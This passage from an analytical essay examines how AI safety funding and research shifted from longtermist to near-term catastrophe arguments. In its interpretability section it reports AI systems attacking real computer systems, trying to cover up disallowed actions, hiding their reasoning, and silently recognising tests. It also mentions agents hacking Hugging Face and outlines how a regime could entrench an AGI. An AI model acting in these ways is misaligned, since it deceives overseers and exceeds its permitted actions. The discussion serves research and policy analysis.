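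A test like this saves lives only if the company then withholds the model or improves its safeguards, or if a government warns the people who run hospitals and power stations. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes the team's mission as producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defences, so that others can coordinate on safety. In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds, so a bad test result should now have consequences, although the companies choose their own thresholds. Evaluations still do well on the other two conditions, because they take weeks or months and even an official who finds talk of extinction absurd may want to know what a new model can do.

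Safeguards against biological misuse prevent deaths more directly. A company trains classifiers, programs that recognise dangerous requests and block the answers, then pays people to look for ways round them. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as many holes in its chemical and biological safeguards as the hundreds of outsiders in its bounty programme. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers since April.

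That took less than eight months, which should appeal to funders who want quick results. But Anthropic measured its ability to find holes in the safeguards. Nobody knows how many attacks the safeguards have prevented, and we may never know, because people who give up on a poisoning plan don't report it. Results in this field are usually measured by proxy, so funders who insist on results may favour work that has a convenient proxy over work that saves more lives.

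Cyberattacks mostly kill indirectly, by disrupting hospitals, water supplies or electricity. After criminals attacked a London pathology company in June 2024, a hospital trust found that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. People don't need any theory about AI to worry about such attacks, and companies can install safeguards quickly. It is harder to see how a cyberattack would kill millions. A long failure of a national electricity grid might do it, but most attacks do far less damage, so cyber safeguards are weakest on the most important condition, preventing mass deaths.

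Securing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, protects the other safeguards, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters. Security officials understand theft by foreign spies very well, so they can see the need for this work without arguments about future generations. Basic protection can come within months, though keeping out the best state intelligence services may take years. Even then, security may mainly delay access to unfiltered models, because other developers tend to catch up and some let anyone download their models.

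Incident reporting saves lives if companies learn of one another's near misses and fix the same faults, as they do in aviation. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Outsiders sometimes investigate incidents too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a technical safety group, helped investigate one in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, over several days. Reporting is cheap and uncontroversial, and governments can introduce it quickly. But it does not help against a catastrophe that has no smaller precursors, the kind some people in AI safety fear most.

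Companies can also monitor and contain their own AI systems, which could stop a dangerous one before it does serious harm.

Pandemic defences probably fit the test best. Testing sewage for new pathogens gives governments earlier warning, good masks let nurses and power-station staff keep working, cleaner indoor air slows the spread, and faster vaccine production shortens the emergency. These defences work in much the same way whether the pathogen came from a terrorist with an AI model, a laboratory accident or an animal market. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, so a donor who is wrong about AI would still have bought something useful. A government can stockpile masks in a year, although refitting a country's buildings for cleaner air would take much longer.

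### Resilience, and its supporters outside longtermism

Pandemic defence is part of the broader aim of societal resilience, a society's ability to keep functioning through a disaster. Resilience also includes spare hospital capacity, power grids that engineers can restart, and software that its owners fix quickly.

Some of the strongest advocates of resilience come from outside the longtermist tradition. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks today and argue that it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, society can't rely only on aligning models with human intentions and stopping them from spreading.

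They see AI differently from most people who warn of imminent catastrophe. They call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They criticise AI chief executives for assuming that superintelligence will remove all such obstacles, and remark that some of the industry's strongest critics assume the same. So a person can support resilience while doubting the usual story of how AI might kill everyone within a few years. This should make it easier to build a coalition for resilience than for almost anything else in AI safety.

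But the members of such a coalition may want very different things. The three researchers are setting up an institute, STABL, which also plans to study job losses and how to reform institutions. Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example, asking how regulators could speed up drug trials so that people benefit from AI's discoveries. Faster trials could save many lives, but not by preventing a catastrophe. A grant for "resilience" might fund respirators or a study of the job market, so a donor who wants to prevent mass death should ask what the money will be used for.

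### Why nuclear war moves up the list

Nuclear war gains more in rank than anything else when a donor switches from existential catastrophe to deaths. Shulman and Thornley take these estimates for the next hundred years from Ord:

| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe | Chance used in their cost-benefit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 5% |

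Nuclear war is a hundredth as likely as AI, and a thirtieth as likely as an engineered pandemic, to cause an existential catastrophe. A longtermist who relied on these numbers would usually give it much lower priority than either. But if each event in the last column killed 5 billion people, nuclear war would rank second, with 250 million expected deaths over the century, compared with 500 million for AI and 150 million for engineered pandemics.

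The comparison with pandemics is somewhat unfair because the 3% is still an estimate of existential risk. It excludes a pandemic that killed a billion people before the world recovered, whereas the 5% for nuclear war covers every full-scale war. A nuclear war might also kill far fewer than 5 billion people. Most deaths in the worst estimates come from famine, after soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, and scientists disagree about how much soot there would be. If a war killed 1 billion, the expected deaths would fall to 50 million, behind pandemics again. Even so, a danger with 50 million expected deaths deserves much more attention from our donor than the 0.1% figure would justify.

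Shorter AI forecasts lower the priority of nuclear risk relative to AI. A 5% chance of nuclear war spread evenly over a century is about 0.5% per decade. If most of the 10% risk from AI falls within the next ten years, AI is about twenty times as likely as nuclear war to cause a disaster in that period. Someone who adopts both the present-people view and shorter forecasts therefore has one reason to rank nuclear war higher and another to rank it lower.

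Funders' recent choices fit the forecasts better than the present-people view. Longview Philanthropy still runs a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, but Coefficient Giving announced a rapid expansion in 2026 for AI and biosecurity. The MacArthur Foundation, once among the largest private funders of nuclear policy work, decided in 2021 to leave the field. Its decision left an obvious gap for a donor who set priorities by deaths this century.

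### What the funders paid for

Coefficient Giving's totals are the best place to check the prediction.

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

Biosecurity funding grew about fivefold in two years, but AI funding grew at least as fast. Biosecurity received about 15% of the combined total in 2024 and 16% in 2025, and its share may end 2026 at around the same level or slightly higher. Pandemic defences fit the test better than most AI research, so I would expect their share to have risen if the newer argument had strongly influenced how the funder divides its money.

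 Shorter AI forecasts would explain why it hasn't.

Coefficient Giving's announcement doesn't divide the AI total by type of work, so its largest grants are a rough guide to what gained support. Its biggest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Neither grant seems aimed at quick, measurable results. The grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, fits the prediction better. Epoch received $68 million over three years, partly to expand its benchmarking, more than double what it received in the previous four years.

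Coefficient Giving also says that most of its work is worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off. Its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals covered both preventing engineered threats and responding to them, which anybody could support. Yet it justified the call by warning that advances in AI and biotechnology "may increase existential risk via multiple pathways". Evidently it can fund work that suits the newer argument about near-term catastrophe while still using the older language of existential risk.

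The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, fits the prediction much more closely. It gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that it will give $250 million in 2026. Its resilience programme covers biological and cyber defences, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million of resilience grants, but it had not published a list of them by November, so their likely effects are hard to judge. The choice of remedy also suits OpenAI, because better vaccines and patched software make society safer without requiring the company to slow down or withhold a product. The grants may still be excellent, but the funder's interests could explain them as well as a moral argument could.

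Other philanthropists still concentrate on AI itself. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* categorises the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that year. The fund distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. About 86% of the roughly $34 million went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. The fund has since announced a prize of $5–20 million for AI companies that start inspecting one another under independent supervision to catch security failures before a model's release, which is close to what the test favours.

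Evaluations have gained support most visibly. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists about $97 million in grants for them, none from before 2024 and nearly all from 2024 and 2025. Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models, received only about $1 million in the same dataset. Roughly $76 million of the evaluations money came from governments, including $36.5 million from Canada and $19.7 million from Australia. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that the AI companies Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropists in late 2023, partly to pay for independent evaluations.

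These totals depend a lot on how the dataset classifies grants. It counts the Canadian and Australian institutes' money as spending on evaluations, but puts the British institute's much larger founding budget under field-building, although that institute is best known for evaluating models. It also includes only $1.5 million for evaluations from Coefficient Giving. Of the $28 million in technical safety grants that the funder had listed for 2024 by late that year, about two-thirds, or roughly $19 million, was for evaluations and benchmarks. Much of this followed a call for proposals on that subject, so one funder's decision can produce what looks like a trend.

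Another, simpler explanation for the growth is that models became capable enough to be worth testing. In 2019, a test for dangerous capabilities would have found almost nothing, because models could barely write a coherent page. By 2024, governments had capable models to test and voters who had heard of them. Few of those governments had been persuaded by longtermism, so they didn't need a replacement for it. The near-term case may instead have given safety researchers a way to talk to them.

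Private investors have put money into security as well. Of the $268.5 million in venture capital that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records, $218.5 million went to four companies that mainly help businesses protect their AI systems from attack. Businesses will pay for that protection whatever they think about catastrophe. Preventing a foreign government from stealing a frontier model is a different service, and these investments are little evidence of whether it gets enough funding.

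### What governments chose to worry about

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Home Office to set up a team on criminal misuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

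*A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes this as a genuine change because the AI Security Institute's agenda shifted to cyberattacks that AI systems can carry out by themselves. The shift looks smaller given that the institute was already testing models for cyber and biological dangers in 2024. It has also kept work that longtermists value. It runs the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million for alignment research whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. It also offers grants of up to £200,000 for unresolved questions in "AI safety and security", so its calls for proposals still use the word "safety".

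The renaming therefore narrowed the institute's remit, mainly by reducing its attention to present harms. That gives some support to Müller and Spielkamp's worry that catastrophic risks crowd out issues such as discrimination, a question the experiments on public distraction could not settle. But it doesn't show that warnings about extinction were responsible. Three days before the announcement, J.D. Vance, the US vice-president, had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. Britain wanted good relations with Washington and investment from AI companies, and "security" was an easier word to use with both. Later that year, the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

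American state laws define catastrophe in a way that also suits the newer argument. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one of a single incident in which a frontier model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have done so in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
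- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Shulman and Thornley set the threshold for a global catastrophe at 5 billion deaths, 100 million times the threshold in California's SB 53. An event could easily be catastrophic under SB 53 and make no difference to humanity's long-term future. The law gives companies a reason to spend money preventing attacks that kill hundreds, which a strict longtermist might regard as a distraction. But the law's list of risks also includes loss of control, and the same precautions may help against much larger disasters.

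The reframing probably did not cause these definitions. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, had already referred to mass-casualty weapons and $500 million in damage. Legislators need thresholds that a court can apply, and no court could decide whether an incident had destroyed humanity's long-term potential.

### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed course

The clearest recent change in a research agenda came from Anthropic's interpretability team on 3 December 2026. The team had spent years trying to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how those parts combine to produce a model's behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and that it is also studying models at other levels of detail.

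This is almost exactly what the test predicts. But the same change could come from a moral argument about people alive now, a belief that little time remains, or finding that one kind of research works better than another. Lindsey's reasons help distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the reasons concern problems that Anthropic already has. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and staff need to find out why and explain it to the public. Reading what a model writes has also become a less dependable way to tell what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that it can similarly learn less than before from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning.

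The other reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate its internal activity into text have worked better. Lindsey says Anthropic now uses monitors based on these tools in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. It starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a description in ordinary words, and the other tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the snapshot. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers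 checked their findings with other methods.

They used the tool before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports this in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts, compared with under 1 percent of real use. This suggests that some tests give a misleading picture of how the model will behave elsewhere. A safety team can act on a result like that immediately, but would find a partial map of the model's components much harder to use.

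None of Lindsey's reasons depends on whose lives count. A longtermist who cared only about the year 3000 could accept them all, because failing to understand a dangerous model in 2027 might ruin that future too. The moral argument therefore does not appear to have contributed directly to the change.

Short timelines are probably part of the reason. A team that expected powerful AI in 2060 could spend another decade on a full explanation and would see little sense in an 18-month horizon. But much of what Lindsey describes has already happened, and the team doesn't need a forecast to know it should investigate an attack from last month.

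Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar turn a year earlier, and its case makes tractability look even more important. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which Nanda wrote with Lewis Smith and six other colleagues, describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that stand directly in the way of AGI going well, with experiments to measure progress. The team had already reported disappointing results on practical tasks with one of the main tools for taking networks apart. Nanda wrote in 2022 that he didn't really identify as a longtermist. His moral views were apparently compatible with years of ambitious reverse-engineering, so they can't easily explain why his team gave it up.

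Donors had little chance to push the field in this direction, either. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 657 interpretability papers in 2025 but only about $1 million in grants over the field's history, and the two teams that changed course work for companies that pay them directly. Those companies' needs may have mattered more than any public argument, since a company whose product has just attacked somebody's computer can use researchers who can explain why.

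If a breakthrough made full explanation look achievable by 2030, researchers who had left that work because it was too hard would probably return, but those who had left because they thought they had only 18 months would probably not. Their response would help to show which reason for leaving matters most.

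## Which work loses support?

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked his readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

The philosopher thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so nearly all of human history might still be ahead of the survivors and their descendants. He expected utilitarians to agree with him because extinction would prevent so much happiness. He also expected people who care little about the sum of happiness but value science, art and progress towards a just world to agree, because the highest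 achievements in all three are probably still to come.

Someone who counts only the deaths of people alive now gets a very different answer. If the population is 8 billion, the war that kills 99% causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing everyone adds 80 million more, or 1% of the total.

Longtermists see a vast difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone only if the survivors of the first would probably recover. If the survivors have a 90% chance of rebuilding, the smaller war destroys a tenth of humanity's expected future, while extinction destroys all of it. If their chance is only 10%, the smaller war destroys nine-tenths of it, and a longtermist has almost as much reason to prevent that war as to prevent extinction. Commenters who replied to Barnes disagreed about which case is more realistic. One saw no reason why humanity wouldn't recover, while another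 thought that a few thousand survivors would remain vulnerable to other disasters for a very long time.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives a stranger reason to value preventing extinction less. If humans died out but most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. If these successors would do as well as humanity, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears. The remaining value is still astronomical, so this hardly changes what a longtermist should do.

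### How people answer Parfit's question

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of the comparison to the public. Their smaller catastrophe killed 80% of people instead of 99%, which made recovery more believable. Participants ranked no catastrophe, the 80% catastrophe and extinction from best to worst. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The researchers classed those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

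Some participants saw only the three outcomes. Others also read a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died. A third group read that humanity would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression, even after a catastrophe that killed 80% of people.

| Participants | No prompt | Reminder of the long-term future | Told the future would be very good |
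|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | Not tested | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | Not tested | 95% |

People seem to focus on the victims. In a survey of Britons by Schubert and colleagues, 44% found extinction uniquely bad when the disaster killed zebras, and 47% did when it sterilised people instead of killing them. The sterilisation result was weaker in the United States, where the difference from the unprompted group narrowly missed statistical significance.

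The 77% can't be taken as the share of Britons who are potential longtermists, because participants in that group were told for certain that humanity would recover and that the future would be wonderful, which are the points a longtermist has to argue for. The 50% is more relevant to advocates, because a short reminder was enough to double the share. An organisation that stops mentioning future generations gives up an effective reminder, though the survey measured only its immediate effect.

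The last row is also suggestive, although the 86% comes from only 28 people, whom the researchers found through an effective altruism newsletter and similar groups. Before 2020, most people who had made existential risk their top cause held a view that few members of the public share unprompted. If the near-term argument attracts people whose answers are closer to the public's, the projects that depend on this view will have fewer defenders when budgets are tight.

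### Refuges

Refuges for rebuilding civilisation lose more support than almost any other work. As Shulman and Thornley acknowledge, refuges would save at most a small portion of the people alive, so nearly all of their value depends on the premise that it would be a great loss if future generations never existed.

If $1.65 billion pays for refuges that hold 10,000 people, and there is a 1% chance anyone will need them, they save 100 lives in expectation, at $16.5 million each. That is more than the $11.8 million at which the US Department of Transportation values a life, and at least 3,000 times what GiveWell's top charities spend to save one. The cost falls to less than two cents a life if we count 10¹⁴ future people, the most restricted of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, and assume that the refuges have a one-in-ten chance of making the difference between extinction and recovery.

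Other work on recovery keeps more of its support because it also helps people alive today. If a nuclear war killed 6 billion people, the 2 billion survivors would need food, so a donor who ignores future generations could still fund research on growing food with little sunlight. She would have no reason to fund an archive intended for readers a thousand years from now.

Shulman and Thornley think governments might fund refuges anyway. Cost-benefit analysis can include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, as well as what they would pay for their own safety. The US Department of Justice, for example, has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year towards humanity's long-term prospects, the government could justify spending

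$5 × 330 million = $1.65 billion a year,

which they say is enough to build extensive refuges.

Somebody still has to persuade the public to care. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to argue openly for their view so that people become willing to pay, and they cite the rise from 23% to 50% to 77% as grounds for optimism. But advocates who have switched to the near-term argument no longer make that case. A movement could adopt all of Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit policy and still leave refuges unfunded, because nobody was telling voters why they might want them.

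More recent experiments give another reason for caution. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance. Preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% for preventing extinction to be society's highest priority.

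Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds in two ways. They asked one group how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be to become the top priority, and then asked the same about human extinction. This cut the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. They trained another group for 10 to 15 minutes in multiplying an event's probability by how good or bad it would be. Neither method made people give extinction higher priority against issues such as healthcare and education.

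These results suggest that changing how people reason about extinction may not change what they want the government to pay for. They don't refute the $5 estimate, though. Neither experiment used the reminder about the long-term future that had worked for Schubert and colleagues, and people can give $5 a year to their sixth priority. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, the median American wanted to spend 11% of the world's income on preventing it, although people are often more generous in surveys that don't ask them to give anything up.

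Refuges on this scale have never existed, so there is no budget that could show whether they have lost support since 2022.

### Making a surviving civilisation better

Longtermists who work on "better futures" try to improve the civilisation that survives, rather than the chance that civilisation survives. To show why this might matter, Barnes compared the two goals. Preventing extinction might move the future from 0% to 1% of its potential, while turning that merely acceptable future into a great one would move it from 1% to 100%.

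Suppose that the best possible future contains 10¹⁶ good lives, Bostrom's estimate for Earth alone.

| Change | Gain if everyone counts | Gain if only people alive now count |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 1% of potential | 10¹⁴ lives | 8 billion people survive |
| 1% to 100% of potential | 9.9 × 10¹⁵ lives | Possibly nothing |

The longtermist values the improvement 99 times as much as survival, but someone who counts only people alive now could see all the value in survival and none in the improvement.

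No donor can fully fund either change, so donors have to compare smaller steps. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and survivors would otherwise achieve 1% of the best future's value. A project that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01% of that value. A project that instead raises survivors' chance of achieving 100% by one percentage point adds 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.79%, which makes it about 79 times as valuable. But if the second project costs 100 times as much, a longtermist should fund the first.

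MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but that the future would then be less than 10% as good as it could be. At 80% and 10%, removing all the risk of catastrophe would gain 2% of the best future's value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. At 99% and 1%, the ratio is almost 10,000. He still concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable, mainly because it's unclear whether anyone knows how to make the distant future better.

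The present-people view removes the premise that a shortfall matters even if nobody alive today suffers from it. In MacAskill's account, the future could be wonderful compared with today and still fall radically short of what was possible. A person alive now would be delighted with such a future. Most of what it lacked would have benefited people who never existed, or who lived long after everyone alive now had died.

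Ryan Greenblatt replied to Barnes that advanced technology might make survivors' lives vastly better, which suggests a way to justify the work. If such technology made people alive today immortal, as he imagined, they would have an enormous personal stake in whether the future reaches 1% or 100% of its potential. This argument is coherent, but it requires bolder forecasts than the claim that AI might kill people. Advocates who dropped longtermism because it put off newcomers are unlikely to want to appeal to immortality instead.

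*Talking about longtermism isn't very important* says that work on better futures is plausibly the one area that needs longtermism. This work also needs a way to predict how today's actions will affect the distant future, and a reason to think the effects will last. The essay leaves open whether the work will stay distinctive. Researchers looking for actions with predictable and lasting benefits may end up recommending stronger institutions and limits on concentrated power, which many people want anyway.

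A longtermist can't easily dismiss work on better futures as too speculative while continuing to work on AI takeover. MacAskill points out that AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run has to judge that this civilisation would be worse than a human one, which is also a guess about the quality of the distant future. The near-term argument doesn't depend on that guess, because a takeover that kills people is bad for them whatever the AI systems build afterwards.

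The newer argument could even lead longtermists to do more of this work. MacAskill expects most people to care much more about near-term catastrophe than about long-term flourishing, which is one reason he thinks flourishing is neglected. If the newer argument persuades governments and ordinary donors to pay for preventing catastrophes, a longtermist's next dollar may do more good on something those funders ignore. A commenter on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* similarly thought longtermists should mostly work on existential risk while it offers easy wins, perhaps for a few decades, and then turn to stranger problems that only they care about.

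Some researchers and funders already seem to be turning to work on better futures. MacAskill wrote *Better Futures* for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI. Coefficient Giving was considering better-futures projects when it renamed its AI programme in 2025.

### Vast suffering in the future

Some longtermists worry more about a terrible future than an empty one. They try to reduce "s-risks", the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, which might come from cruel regimes, conflicts between powerful AI systems or factory farming that spreads beyond Earth. This work depends on the premise that suffering counts equally whenever it happens. Taken literally, the present-people view removes that premise and almost all of the reason for the work, because nearly all the potential victims have yet to be born or built.

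Many people who reject longtermism deny that failing to create a happy person is a loss, but still think it wrong to create someone whose life will be dreadful. Philosophers call this combination the Asymmetry. Someone who accepts it can lose all interest in refuges and better futures and still think that preventing s-risks is extremely important. Support for s-risk work therefore depends partly on why people stopped using the longtermist argument.

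Such a person may also have doubts about preventing extinction. Barnes noted that reducing the risk of a global catastrophe could make things worse on balance if the future will contain more suffering than happiness. The near-term argument gives no reason to consider this possibility, because it covers only people alive today. A commenter on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* had the opposite concern, that some effective altruists who worry about animal suffering would welcome extinction if they had no hope for the distant future.

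If s-risk work shrinks, doubts about whether these risks can be reduced may explain it better than the new argument for AI safety does. MacAskill reports that many s-risk researchers have come to think they are "clueless" about how to reduce them, and cites a post about a change of leadership at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which specialises in s-risks. He thinks suffering should get perhaps four to ten times as much weight as happiness, but suspects that work on making good futures better is generally a higher priority, partly because s-risks are so hard to reduce.

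### Digital minds

Research on digital minds concerns whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests, and how people should treat them if so. The longtermist case for this research rests mostly on how many such systems there could be. MacAskill thinks the vast majority of beings that humanity creates will probably be AI systems, so a mistake about their moral status could affect most of the minds that ever exist. An advocate who counts only people alive now has to leave these AI systems out, because they aren't people and most don't exist yet.

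But if AI is near, digital minds are too. Companies already run millions of copies of their models, and anyone who thinks one of them might suffer is worrying about a being that exists now. That concern doesn't depend on longtermism, though it does require giving moral weight to nonhumans, as concern for farmed hens does. People who expect no conscious AI for decades can't make this argument.

Funders still support work on digital sentience and AI welfare. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund jointly offered grants for research on digital sentience. In April of that year, Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of its models, and in August it gave some versions of Claude the ability to end abusive conversations. EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund is also open to funding some work in this area.

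Digital minds research is therefore growing from very little, in the same years that organisations were dropping the word "longtermism". The most likely reason is that chatbots now hold long conversations and talk about their own feelings, which makes the subject seem less like science fiction. Its funding is still tiny compared with Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety. Funding totals alone can't rule out that a faster shift of the whole field towards preventing mass death would have left the subject with even less.

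### Lock-in and space

Lock-in happens when society passes a point after which its values or institutions are very unlikely to change, even over extremely long periods. In the past, rulers died, their successors disagreed with them, and new technologies and foreign rivals upset their plans. MacAskill describes how a dominant power might use AGI to remove these obstacles:

1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to want to enforce it.
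2. It gives that AGI control over the military and the police, or builds other systems for them that will obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that the working systems still have the goals they started with.

On the present-people view, a lasting dictatorship matters only for its effect on people alive today, who have about 250 billion years of life left between them by Lewis's estimate. A worldwide dictatorship that ruled 8 billion people at a time for a million years would span 8 × 10¹⁵ years of life, or 32,000 times as many. A donor who ignores future generations therefore loses almost all of the longtermist's reason to prevent lock-in. But 250 billion years of life under a dictator would still be a disaster, so she has plenty of reason to stop one from taking power.

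A donor who counts only present people would still choose different projects from one who also counts future generations. MacAskill thinks that the later subjects of a dictatorship would probably endorse it, because their rulers could choose the preferences of new AI systems and perhaps even of children. The people who resented the dictator would mostly be those who remembered life before the coup, and preventing the coup protects them. Agreements that expire after a few years, which he suggests as a way to keep humanity's options open, mainly protect later generations' choices, so the first donor would value them much less.

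This distinction also matters for space governance, the study of who should be able to claim resources beyond Earth and under what rules. MacAskill expects AGI to drive such rapid technological progress that many of the relevant inventions might arrive within years or decades. Governments might then have to make the important decisions about space within the lifetimes of people alive today.

That makes the decisions near, but if governments divide up the solar system in 2045, most of the people who gain from a fair division may still live thousands of years later. Near-term advocates can still worry about weapons in orbit or a company that becomes too powerful by mining asteroids, but they have little reason to care how fairly humanity settles other stars. The argument that AI is near therefore supports much of the work on lock-in, but only a small part of the work on space.

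### Research on priorities, and the Oxford closures

Global priorities research uses philosophy and economics to try to work out which problems deserve the most attention. Barnes listed it, along with institutional reform and patient philanthropy, as longtermist work that a focus on catastrophes neglects. Patient philanthropists invest money so that later donors can give more. All three kinds of work make sense only if there is time to wait for the benefits. Priorities research also depends on the ranking of problems still being open, so a movement that already tells recruits that AI may kill them has less use for research on whether another problem matters more.

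Two of the best-known institutes for this kind of work have closed. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, shut on 16 April 2024. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, where Greaves and others developed much of the academic case for longtermism, closed in 2025. The closures came soon after organisations stopped using the word "longtermism", but the dates alone don't show that longtermist research had lost its backers.

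In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute attributed its closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. According to the institute, the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The freeze began about two years before Nanda and Alexander published their posts, and because the institute was barred from raising money, its closure doesn't show that donors had lost interest.

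The closure of the Global Priorities Institute is also weak evidence by itself, because a university institute depends on its faculty and its senior researchers' plans as well as its donors. Academic work on longtermism continued, and *Essays on Longtermism* came out the same year.

The kind of question that gets attention has changed more clearly. The Global Priorities Institute studied problems whose importance doesn't depend on AI, such as how to compare populations of different sizes. Forethought studies what to do about lock-in, space and digital minds, assuming that AGI may arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* recommends this kind of shift. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon could explain the change even if nobody's moral views had changed, as they could for the interpretability teams that gave up on fully explaining their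 models.

The more abstract research may have encouraged people to think clearly about how wild the future could be. A commenter on that essay had the impression that most people who try to do this are longtermists, and that other people's AI safety work would often be more useful if they did it too. If he is right, the field could lose some of this thinking when it stops producing longtermists, even if it keeps all its projects. However, the essay's author thought it somewhat plausible that talk of longtermism had also driven away capable people who disliked philosophy.

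### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives began arguing in public about who should be in charge once AI systems are much more capable than people, a question longtermists had discussed for years. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited people familiar with internal discussions and reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, although he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases.

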